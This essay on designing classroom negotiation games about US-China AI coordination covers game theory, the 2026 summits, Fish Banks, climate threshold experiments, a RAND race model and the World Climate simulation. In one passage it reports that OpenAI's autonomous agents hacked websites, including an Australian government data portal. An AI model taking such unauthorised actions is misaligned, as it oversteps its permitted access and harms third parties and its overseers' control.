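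The American economist Thomas Schelling thought that rivals could cooperate without common ends. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that most conflicts are bargaining situations, in which each side's best move depends on the other's and both want to avoid certain outcomes, such as a war that neither chose. The political scientist Robert Keohane extended this reasoning to international institutions in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that self-interested states set up international bodies because these provide information about who is complying, make each new agreement easier to reach and damage the reputation of states that cheat. The payoff table shows how this could work. A country that rushes while the other tests gains one extra point. If the other side notices and rushes from then on, the cheat loses two points in every later round, so cheating makes sense only for a country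 that expects few later rounds or expects to go unnoticed.

Rivals have interests of this kind in AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, the introduction to a longer paper, argues that neither country alone can manage the dangers of very capable AI, such as a small group developing a new weapon of mass destruction or autonomous agents setting off a crisis. It also warns that cooperation will take deliberate diplomacy.

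AI could undermine both of the conditions that make cheating unprofitable. A government that expects its lead to settle the contest need not fear retaliation in later rounds, and satellites can't detect a better training method. Supporters of the interests view can answer that the most capable systems still need large numbers of advanced chips in large buildings, which inspectors could count. That argument holds for now, but it weakens as developers learn to do more with the same chips.

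The third position comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who asked how citizens with different religions and moralities could live under the same rules. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he proposed an "overlapping consensus", in which each group endorses the rules for its own reasons. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain had reported something similar in the 1940s, during UNESCO's enquiry into human rights, where the participants agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. A party to an overlapping consensus would keep the rules even if it became the stronger side.

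Gabriel (2020), of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that AI systems should follow principles that treat people fairly and win wide support among people who disagree about values. In *AI, Values, and Alignment*, a set of notes on the article, mrkdh16 reports that Gabriel's leading example of such agreement is human rights, because Western, Islamic, African and Confucian traditions can all justify them. Gabriel (2022) applied Rawls to AI more directly in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, and held that systems that shape the basic structure of society must meet a standard of public justification. Gabriel was asking which principles should govern AI systems, so applying his approach to agreements between rival governments is a further step. Rawls, too, had in mind mainly the citizens of one democracy, who already share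 courts and elections.

An overlap can also be empty if the parties have only agreed on a phrase vague enough for each to read in its own way. Whoever chooses the procedure for finding the overlap also brings moral assumptions to the choice, a difficulty that comes up in the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's interview *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*. The best response is to make the parties apply the rule to particular cases. Their reasons can differ as long as they reach the same verdicts on the cases that matter, and where their verdicts differ, they learn what they still need to negotiate. This exposes an empty agreement quickly, though it doesn't make the procedure neutral.

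Much of the dispute depends on how easily one party can cheat without being detected. If inspectors can detect a secret training run, the parties' own interests can give them most of the reason they need to comply. If inspectors cannot, an agreement lasts only as long as the parties would keep it without being watched, which requires either shared goals or a rule that each side believes in for its own reasons.

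### AI coordination at the end of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI, which the White House said would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The two governments did not settle on a name for the talks, which the Chinese foreign ministry called the China-US AI Dialogue. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to the term.

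The incident channel depends on the two governments' interests. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Neither government gains from mistaking an accident for an attack, so both have reason to want a telephone line, whatever they think of each other.

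Making the hotline useful is harder. A government that had launched a deliberate attack would also call and say it was an accident, so a call reassures the other side only if the caller can back up the claim, for example by handing over the agents' logs or shutting the agents down in a way the other side can check. The governments would also have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the calls. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, called these "the real questions" before the Shenzhen summit. The two governments could answer them without sharing any values, because they are questions about procedure and monitoring.

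Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, similarly said in a speech on 10 November that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings and to let the two sides compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that "our interests will not always coincide".

The leaders' statements on human control come closer to an overlapping consensus. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". Rediff's *Humans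 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. In a Czech report, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and asks whether Bessent's rule would let a commander approve a whole operation at once or require a person to confirm each strike. At the end of November, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

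Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower pledge in November 2024, that humans and not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. That pledge covers a single decision, and both sides know what a nuclear weapon is. The new one, if China accepts Bessent's version of it, covers every "major" operation, and each general staff could define "major" to suit itself. So far the two governments share a phrase that nobody has tested on a hard case.

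Rawls's distinction suggests asking whether either side would keep its promises after pulling ahead. The available signs suggest a truce. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks, which implies that he might be less willing to if the lead shrank. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Three days before the Shenzhen talks, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump also spoke against global AI regulation at the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders where Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

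Differences in values matter most over mass surveillance, which the preview of the talks lists alongside military uses as a possible flashpoint. Both governments fear hacking and home-made bioweapons, so they can look for safeguards together. But they may disagree about whether a surveillance system that works as intended does any harm, and a hotline cannot help settle that disagreement.

Coordination between companies has gone further on paper. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out its four layers:

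1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

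The companies added dates when they met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that they "will aim" to hold the board committee's first review by the end of January.

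By Keohane's account, the commitment does well at providing information but does little to penalize cheating. It is voluntary, each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the four layers limits how fast anyone builds. The dilemma over rushing therefore remains, though a company that rushes would now have to explain itself to more people. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, might still penalize a company that breaks the commitment, because it can act against companies that deceive their customers and a broken public promise might count as deception. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the document in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing the most advanced AI remain unanswered.

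The signatories also wrote that they would carry out the controls whether or not a law required them, which is a claim about their values. Self-interest would also explain the promise, because customers want products they can trust, a voluntary scheme may head off a stricter law, and one company's accident damages the whole industry. Outsiders can tell the two explanations apart only when a control becomes expensive, for instance when an auditor objects a week before a launch. By then, the people who made the promise may have left. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, had resigned by the Shenzhen summit.

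Interests explain nearly everything the governments and companies had arranged by early December. This supports Schelling's and Keohane's accounts of how cooperation starts, but it is weaker evidence that interests are enough, since no party has yet kept a promise that seriously harmed its own interests. Fuller's hope for a common purpose appears mainly in the speeches.

### Turning one aim into a testable sentence

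Of the six aims, seeing another party's position is probably the best for a first game on this subject. American and Chinese officials already give the same words different meanings, and a negotiator who can foresee the other side's reading can word an agreement to avoid confusion. The skill is also useful whichever of the three positions turns out to be right, and it helps with the agreements between opposed states that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising consider necessary. Commitment to common ends might matter more in the long run, but a designer who chose it would be relying on an afternoon's play to change players' values.

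Suppose an instructor has three hours and forty students, half playing the United States and half playing China, who will negotiate the rules of the incident channel. A typical first draft of the aim might be "Players will appreciate the importance of cooperation on AI." Almost everyone who signs up for such a session would already agree with that. "Players will understand the other side's position" is better because it describes the right change, but it doesn't include a way to tell whether that change has happened.

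The instructor can fix this by writing ten clauses for an agreement between the two governments, different from the ones that come up in play. One might oblige each side to name an officer who answers the line at any hour. Another might have both sides publish a list of the military systems that use AI, and a third might commit both to the term "super intelligence". Specialists on each government then mark whether it would accept or refuse each clause, and the instructor replaces any clause on which specialists on the same government disagree. Later the students mark the same clauses on behalf of the government they did not play. Someone who guesses will get five out of ten on average. For comparison, another forty students on the same course spend the three hours on a lecture and readings about the two governments, and each marks the clauses for one government.

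The aim then becomes: "Two weeks after the session, players will correctly predict the other government's answer on an average of at least seven of ten new clauses, and at least one more than students who spent the same time on a lecture and readings." The instructor sets the figures seven and one by judging how much improvement would be worth an afternoon, and should write them down before anyone plays.

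The test measures agreement with specialists, who can be wrong about a government and may be out of date by the next summit. It also doesn't measure sympathy, since a player who predicts refusals accurately can use that knowledge to corner the other side as easily as to meet its concerns. Still, the test can show that the claim is false. The claim is false if the players average six. It is also false if they average eight but the lecture group averages seven and a half, because the game would then have added too little to be worth running.

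## Setting the payoffs

Having chosen an aim to test, the instructor whose students will negotiate the AI incident channel must decide what counts as winning, because players will work for that whatever they are told the session is about. If both teams win by signing any agreement within three hours, the quickest way to win is to delete every clause that somebody dislikes, and the students won't learn what the other government refuses. Instead, each team could have a private list of what its government wants, score points for getting it, and score nothing if there is no agreement. A team then does well only by working out what the other side will accept, which is the skill the instructor means to test.

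### Changing one number

A designer who sets the payoffs also takes a position on what kind of problem the AI race is. Changing one number in the earlier table, where two countries test or rush, produces a different game. The figures below are invented, and each is one country's payoff.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both test** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **It rushes, the other tests** | 4 | 2 | 4 |
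| **It tests, the other rushes** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both rush** | 1 | 1 | minus 5 |
| **Best choice** | Always rush | Do what the other does | Do the opposite of the other |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Here the country that rushes alone gets only 2, perhaps because customers avoid an untested product. Neither country wants to rush unless it fears that the other will. In chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other, two rushed systems cause a disaster, so each country hopes to frighten the other into giving way.

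*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI safety risks, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one prisoner's dilemma, the reader plays the defence minister of a mid-sized state, negotiating limits on drones that kill without human confirmation. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limits.

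Others dispute whether the AI race as a whole is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that the term requires defecting to be the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the other side does. That depends on the payoff of 4 in the table. If the country that rushes may lose control of its own system, 4 is too high, and at anything below 3 the race becomes a stag hunt. Players cannot settle this by playing, because the designer chooses the payoffs beforehand.

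### Winning together

In a fully cooperative game, the players share one score, so the two countries would have no reason to rush. In the board game Pandemic, for example, players must cure four diseases before outbreaks overwhelm the world, and they all win or all lose. The World Game seminar of 1969 also set one target for everybody.

When all players want the same result, the remaining difficulty is working out what to do. If six players each hold data on one stage of making advanced chips, for example, they can find the bottleneck only by pooling what they know. Such a game can teach facts about interdependence or an understanding of delay, but players cannot learn from it why governments that already have the facts still rush. One confident player also tends to direct everyone else, since the others share the same goal and have little reason to object. Designers can limit this by letting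 players see only their own cards or by putting them under time pressure.

### Fish Banks

Dennis Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), devised Fish Banks to teach the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource ruin it because each gains by taking more. Players run fishing companies, and each year they buy, sell and order ships, decide where to send them and negotiate with one another. A computer calculates the catch and how many fish remain. Olsen's *One fish, two fish, one fish* describes a university class that played the game in four teams.

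In an invented example, four companies share a fishing ground. One extra ship lands fish worth 100 and costs 40 to run, but it leaves fewer fish to breed, which reduces the value of later catches by 80. The companies share that loss equally, so each bears 20. The ship's owner gains 40 (100 − 40 − 20), while each of the other three loses 20. Every company therefore has reason to buy a ship. If all four do, each gains 40 from its own ship but loses 60 from the other three, and ends up 20 worse off than if nobody had bought one.

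This is a prisoner's dilemma with four players, but it unfolds over years. Companies can see the fish stock fall, make a deal and punish whoever breaks it. They also discover the damage only after they have paid for the ships.

In *Fishbanks*, a set of slides introducing the game, Sterman tells players to maximise their net worth, which is their bank balance plus the value of their fleet. He also tells them that the team with the highest net worth wins, which is a different goal. A company that wants money should accept a quota that makes every company 100 richer, but one that only wants to come first gains nothing from that quota and should prefer a ruined fishery if the ruin hurts its rivals more. A prize for first place therefore removes much of the shared interest the game is supposed to be about. It would be better to compare each team with a fixed standard, such as its share of what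 the fishery could have earned under the best quota.

Fish left in the sea count for nothing in the final score, so teams have no reason to spare any in the last year. To counter this, an instructor can hide which year is last or give teams credit for the surviving stock.

Fish Banks works best when a class plays it twice. *Fishbanks*, the MIT page for the web version by Meadows, Sterman and King, lists auctions of new boats, permits and quotas among the policies an instructor can add. A class can fish without limits, watch the stock collapse, and then try again under a quota. Because the same people play both times, they cannot easily blame the first collapse on greedy classmates. Some of the improvement in the second run comes from practice, though, so an instructor with two groups should have one start with the quota. The *Fishbanks* page from Forio, which sells access to the game, allows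 45 to 75 minutes for play and 30 to 90 for the debrief, so two runs would take most of an afternoon.

### A target the whole group must reach

Overfishing does its damage gradually, but in a threshold game the group is safe if its total contribution reaches a set amount and in danger if it falls short. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which groups of six played such a game with real money. Each player started with €40 and in each of ten rounds gave €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund. The group needed €120, an average of €20 each. If it succeeded, everyone kept whatever they had not given, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it failed, the players lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending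 on the version.

| Risk of loss | Each keeps if all give €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| **50%** | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| **10%** | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 per cent risk, failure was more profitable than success. At 50 per cent, success and giving nothing both paid €20 on average. A cautious player should prefer a certain €20 to an even chance of €40 or nothing, but nine groups out of ten failed. The result at 90 per cent is the most interesting, because half the groups failed even though success was worth five times as much to each member as giving nothing.

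The temptation to free ride, or benefit while others pay, explains how this can happen. Suppose one player refuses to give and the other five have given €20 each, making €100. Those five do better to add €4 each and keep €16 for certain than to stop there and keep €2 on average. If they add the money, the refuser keeps €40, twice what she would have had by paying her share, but if they don't, she can expect only €4. Each player can therefore hope that the others will cover for her, and the group can fail if several players hope so at once. The failing groups at 90 per cent missed the target only narrowly, which fits this explanation.

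Players in that experiment could not make promises to each other. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, later ran a version with the same starting sum and target, but in dollars. Twice during the game, players could propose a group total and pledge their own share, though neither was binding. A group that missed the target was certain to lose 90 per cent of its remaining money, which on average equals a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Nine groups out of ten reached the target. The players, the country and the form of the penalty all differed from the earlier experiment, so communication may not fully explain their success. But Hurlstone and colleagues describe a more direct comparison by Tavoni and colleagues, who forced three poor players to give the maximum and three rich ones to give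 nothing for the first three rounds. Groups kept to that pattern unless they could make pledges, which greatly improved their chances of reaching the target.

Inequality matters for AI as well, since few countries can build the most advanced systems and many would suffer from an accident. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reran the 90 per cent version and compared it with groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. It found that unequal starting amounts led to an unfair division of the burden. A game in which every player starts with the same amount hides this problem.

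### When nobody knows where the line is

Milinski's players knew they needed €120. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the target. They put 400 German students in groups of ten and told them nothing about climate change. Each student had €11 to spend on up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents and ten expensive ones at €1. Each chip bought paid 5 cents to every player in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15, but a separate €20 covered the loss so that nobody left out of pocket. Before buying, each player announced a proposed group target and a personal pledge, neither binding.

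With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, a player loses money by cheating. If everyone buys 15 chips, each player ends with €12.50, which is €5 left over plus €7.50 from the chips. A player who skips the five expensive chips saves €5 but brings the group down to 145, below the threshold, and ends with €2.25.

In another version, a spinning wheel set the threshold after the game, anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Each chip above 100 reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. A €1 chip was worth 20 cents to its buyer (5 cents plus 1 per cent of the €15 at stake) and €2 to the ten players together. The group would therefore have done best to buy all 200 chips, but no individual had reason to buy even one €1 chip. Without those chips the group could not get past 100, and below 100 a 10-cent chip returned only 5 cents to its buyer.

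| | Proposed total | Pledged total | Chips bought | Groups that escaped the loss | Players who trusted the pledges "very much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Line and loss known** | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 47% |
| **Loss uncertain (€10 to €20)** | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 | 56% |
| **Line uncertain (100 to 200)** | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 10% |
| **Both uncertain** | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 | 11% |

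Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce contributions, but uncertainty about the threshold that triggered it halved them, even though people pledged more. Most gave less than they had pledged, and many said afterwards that they had used their pledge to get others to contribute.

The four groups of students gave similar answers about trusting people in general, with between 21 and 27 per cent trusting others "very much". They differed in how much they trusted the other players in their game, because in two of the versions those players had every reason to keep their word. So if students leave a game about AI treaties trusting each other, the reason may be the payoffs rather than shared values, and the trust may not last if the payoffs change.

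Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how uncertain the tipping point can be before players gain by cheating. Suppose the group is about to buy enough chips to be completely safe. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1 but forgoes 5 cents, a net gain of 95 cents. The group's risk of disaster rises by one divided by the width of the range of possible tipping points, measured in chips, which costs her €15 times that fraction on average. The gain and the cost are equal when the range is 15 divided by 0.95, or about 15.8 chips wide. In any wider range, she gains by cheating.

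Their experiment supported this. When the line was between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. When it was between 140 and 160, all ten groups failed.

Uncertainty about the line does not always reduce contributions. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play in groups of five. Uncertainty reduced contributions when groups had to give about three-quarters of their money to reach the expected line, but made no significant difference when they had to give about half. An uncertain line may therefore matter most when groups must give up a large share of their money.

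Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system becomes dangerous, so a promise to stop before that point resembles the version of the game with the spinning wheel. Better safety tests might narrow the range of possible danger points. In an experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, seven in ten groups that received a precise warning halfway through the game contributed enough to reach the expected line, compared with three in ten groups that received no warning. With so few groups, that difference could be due to chance. A vaguer warning barely helped.

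The dividing line moves with the stakes, however. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would make cooperation possible even when the line could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. An agreement could therefore hold despite great uncertainty about the line if the catastrophe were enormous compared with the cost of avoiding it. The formula implies this, but the students never faced a loss that large. The formula also assumes that the parties believe missing the line would cause the loss. Every student knew that missing it would cost at least €10, whereas a government that thinks AI probably isn't dangerous is more like Milinski's players facing a 10 per cent risk.

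### Root's model of the race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Root looks for equilibria, pairs of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, and adds complications to the model one at a time.

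1. The two countries play once, in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do.
2. Breakthroughs on the way to AGI produce destabilising "wonder weapons".
3. The countries play repeatedly.
4. Either may strike first to stop the other.
5. Dangers common to both build up over time, through misuse, the spread of the technology or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

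The second, third and fourth steps all make the competition worse. Repeated play normally helps cooperation, but it may not here if a lead won in one round carries over into the next and leaves the loser too weak to retaliate. In Root's account, only the fifth step could create conditions for cooperation, which would be aimed at stopping AGI from spreading.

The two-country table shows how shared danger could have this effect, and how much danger it would take. Suppose each country that rushes adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster that hurts both. Rushing still earns a country one extra point whatever the other does, but it now also lowers that country's expected score by 5 per cent of the damage it would suffer in a disaster.

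| Damage to each country | Each gets if both test | Each gets if both rush | Better choice for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3 | 1 | Rush |
| **16 points** | 3 | minus 0.6 | Rush |
| **40 points** | 3 | minus 3 | Test |

The switch comes when the damage reaches 20 points, because 5 per cent of that equals the one point gained by rushing. In the middle row, both countries expect to end up below zero and still rush. A country that stopped alone would get minus 0.8, because the other's system could still cause the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this zone the "suicide region" and uses a more elaborate model to argue that the United States and China are in it. It also argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a newsletter on an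 earlier study, the choice between racing and cooperating similarly depends on how the risks compare with the advantage of being first.

These models treat each country as a single decision-maker, although private companies build most of the AI and may gain from a race that harms their own country. The models also need a figure for the damage from a disaster that has never happened. Governments that read the same evidence can put the damage at 10 points or at 40, and so disagree about which game they are playing. Players will learn that racing is inevitable if the designer prints "16" on a card, and that it is stupid if the designer prints "40". It would be more honest to let the teams argue for a number before they play, or to give them different private estimates.

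Sabotage needs the same care. For Root, it is the bad result of a race. Under the proposal known as MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), the threat of sabotage keeps the peace, because anyone who tried to build a superintelligent system would expect rivals to wreck the project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers this kind of deterrence worth further scrutiny, but warns that if projects become resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. A game with a sabotage card should therefore make clear whether a rival can see the threat in time to stop, and whether players can answer sabotage with something worse.

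### Too kind or too harsh

A fully cooperative game leaves out the temptation that makes AI governance hard. A harsh game, such as Root's first four steps, may persuade students that cooperation is hopeless, even though the designer built that hopelessness into the game.

Beginners need to understand a problem before they can plan against it, and the kind game helps because players share more information when they aren't trying to outwit each other. It also lets a mixed group practise finding a joint solution, which real negotiators must do once they have decided to cooperate. The great advantage of the harsh game is that students experience the temptation to defect. After cheating a partner they like, they will understand why treaties include inspectors. For a first game on AI governance, the harsh payoffs are the better starting point if the players can change them.

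If the payoffs make cooperation too easy, nobody asks how to check a promise, and the players talk only about who should do which task. When someone asks afterwards why real governments don't behave like this, the players can only answer that politicians are foolish. If the payoffs make cooperation too hard, everyone rushes in the first round, people stop talking and every table finishes the same way. Students rightly complain that the game is rigged.

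Cooperation in class can also be misleading. Students lose nothing real by giving up points, so they may cooperate in a harsh game because their friends or the teacher are watching. The players in these experiments risked money, and Barrett and Dannenberg kept them anonymous. A teacher can at least keep choices secret and attach a small prize to each player's own score.

Milinski's design adapts easily to AI. Six companies each have 40 engineers and must together assign 120 to testing a shared kind of model, or face a 90 per cent chance of an accident that shuts them all down. The same class could play this version, then a second in which the number needed is a random figure between 60 and 180, and then the second version again with an auditor who takes 30 engineers from any company that assigns fewer than 20. If the others make up the shortfall, a company that assigns nobody keeps 40 engineers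 without the auditor but only 10 with one, while a company that assigns 20 keeps 20.

Trial runs should show whether the payoffs in the first version are about right. If every group reaches 120, the accident is too frightening or the target too easy, and if none do, players may stop trying before the auditor appears. A mixture of successes and near misses, like the one Milinski's groups produced at 90 per cent, lets a class compare two outcomes under the same rules.

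## Tying negotiation to a computer model: the World Climate exercise

In the threshold experiments, the researchers set the amount of money that would keep a group safe. In World Climate, a role-play of the United Nations climate talks, a climate model calculates the effects of the players' choices. Players represent countries and promise to cut emissions. About a second later, they can see how warm the world would be in 2100 if everyone kept their promises. The model, C-ROADS, comes from Climate Interactive, an American non-profit, and the MIT Sloan School of Management.

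Sterman, Franck and colleagues (2015) write in *WORLD CLIMATE* that they thought such a tool necessary because governments had so far failed to agree on cutting emissions. They add that many countries could not have ratified a binding treaty anyway, since too few of their citizens supported one. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, count more than 42,000 players in 77 countries between August 2015 and May 2018. The exercise is an official resource for schools in France, Germany and South Korea.

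### What C-ROADS calculates

Each delegation enters the year its emissions will stop growing, the year they will start to fall, and the percentage by which they will fall each year. It also chooses, on two scales from 0 to 100, how hard it will work to prevent deforestation and to plant trees.

C-ROADS adds up the delegations' emissions and tracks the carbon as it moves between the air, plants, soils and four layers of the ocean. It uses the greenhouse gases left in the air to calculate how much extra heat the earth retains, and from that the temperature and sea level. It also calculates ocean acidity. The model is a set of differential equations, each giving the rate at which one quantity changes, and the computer solves them in small time steps until 2100. Its results closely match the historical record since 1850 and the projections of much larger climate models.

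Players are most surprised that carbon dioxide keeps building up in the air after emissions have stopped growing. The facilitator usually explains this with a bathtub, where emissions are the tap and the plants and oceans that absorb carbon dioxide are the drain. The water rises as long as the tap runs faster than the drain, so turning the tap down a little only makes the water rise more slowly. At present the tap runs about twice as fast as the drain. Experiments show that even highly educated adults, including many with scientific training, make mistakes about bathtubs and bank accounts too.

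### A session, with one round in numbers

A session lasts one and a half to three hours. Players join one of six delegations and read a two-page memo on their country's emissions, public opinion and negotiating aims. The facilitator, playing the UN Secretary-General, gives a short talk on climate change and asks them to keep warming well below 2 °C. Each delegation sets its emissions and decides how much to pay into the UN's Green Climate Fund or ask from it. The delegations negotiate face to face, and then someone from each makes a short speech announcing its pledge and the concessions it wants from the others.

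The table shows a plausible first round with invented pledges. Starting emissions are close to recent levels and are given in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels.

| Delegation | Now | First pledge | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 12 | Steady until 2035, then down 1% a year | 10.3 |
| **Other developing nations** | 9.5 | Up 2% a year until 2040, then steady | 12.5 |
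| **United States** | 5 | Steady until 2030, then down 2% a year | 3.3 |
| **Other developed nations** | 5 | Steady until 2030, then down 1% a year | 4.1 |
| **India** | 3 | Up 3% a year until 2040, then steady | 4.5 |
| **European Union** | 2.5 | Steady until 2030, then down 4% a year | 1.1 |
| **World** | 37 | | 35.8 |

Every delegation has made a pledge, and global emissions peak at about 39 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year around 2040. Clearing land adds roughly another 4 billion tonnes a year, while plants and oceans remove about 21 billion. By 2050, ten years after the peak, emissions have fallen to about 36 billion tonnes, but the air still gains about 19 billion tonnes a year (36 + 4 − 21). Over the whole period it gains about 500 billion tonnes. Each 7.8 billion tonnes raises the concentration by one part per million, so the concentration rises from about 430 parts per million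 to about 495.

This only approximates C-ROADS, which recalculates the removals at every step, but the shape is typical. Rooney-Varga and colleagues say that in many first rounds, global emissions peak between 2030 and 2040 and then fall slightly. In their experience, the first round has always fallen short of the 2 °C goal and often leads to about 3.3 °C of warming by 2100.

Players then ask what went wrong, and the facilitator uses C-ROADS to show them the bathtub, along with maps of coastal cities under higher seas. Then they negotiate again. Suppose that in the second round all six delegations agree to cut emissions by 4 per cent a year from 2030. Fossil emissions fall to about 17 billion tonnes by 2050, and land clearing brings the total to 21 billion, which matches the removals. The concentration levels off at about 465. Emissions would have to keep falling after that, because plants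 and oceans absorb less once the concentration stops rising. Sterman told MIT Sloan that players usually negotiate a stronger agreement in the second round. The session may include a third round, and it ends with a debrief in which players can keep testing ideas on the model.

### What the surveys found

The 2018 evaluation covered 2,042 players in 39 sessions in eight countries, from students at an American middle school to executives at MIT. They filled in surveys before and after the session, usually within a few days of it. Rooney-Varga and colleagues analysed only the 42 per cent of players who were new to the exercise and completed enough of both surveys.

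The surveys asked about the causes and effects of climate change and about the bathtub problem. They also measured urgency (worry, fear, anger and similar feelings), hope, and intent, meaning how likely players thought they were to cut their own emissions, talk to others about climate change or take political action. The first two rows of the table below show the percentage of players who answered correctly, and the other rows show average scores out of 100.

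| | All players | Americans who oppose regulating markets | Americans who favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans are the main cause** | 74 → 85 | 65 → 82 | 86 → 91 |
| **The bathtub problem** | 33 → 50 | 30 → 52 | 50 → 64 |
| **Effects of climate change** | 89 → 92 | 88 → 92 | 91 → 94 |
| **Urgency** | 74 → 79 | 70 → 77 | 76 → 80 |
| **Hope** | 61 → 65 | 62 → 65 | 55 → 59 |
| **Intent to act** | 81 → 85 | 79 → 84 | 83 → 87 |

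All six gains for the whole group are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. Dividing each gain by the spread of people's answers, a common way to judge its size, gives values from 0.20 for hope to 0.38 for urgency, where 0.3 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The gain on the bathtub problem is the most impressive because people find the idea so hard, but half the players still got the problem wrong after a session built around that idea.

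Rooney-Varga and colleagues found much larger gains among the third of players who began with the lowest scores. Their urgency rose from 59 to 69 and their intent from 61 to 72, while the top third's scores fell by a point or two. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to the top scorers having little room to improve. That is part of the explanation, but people who score unusually low one day also tend to score closer to their average the next, so some of the bottom third's gain would probably have appeared without any session. This effect can't explain the rise across the whole group.

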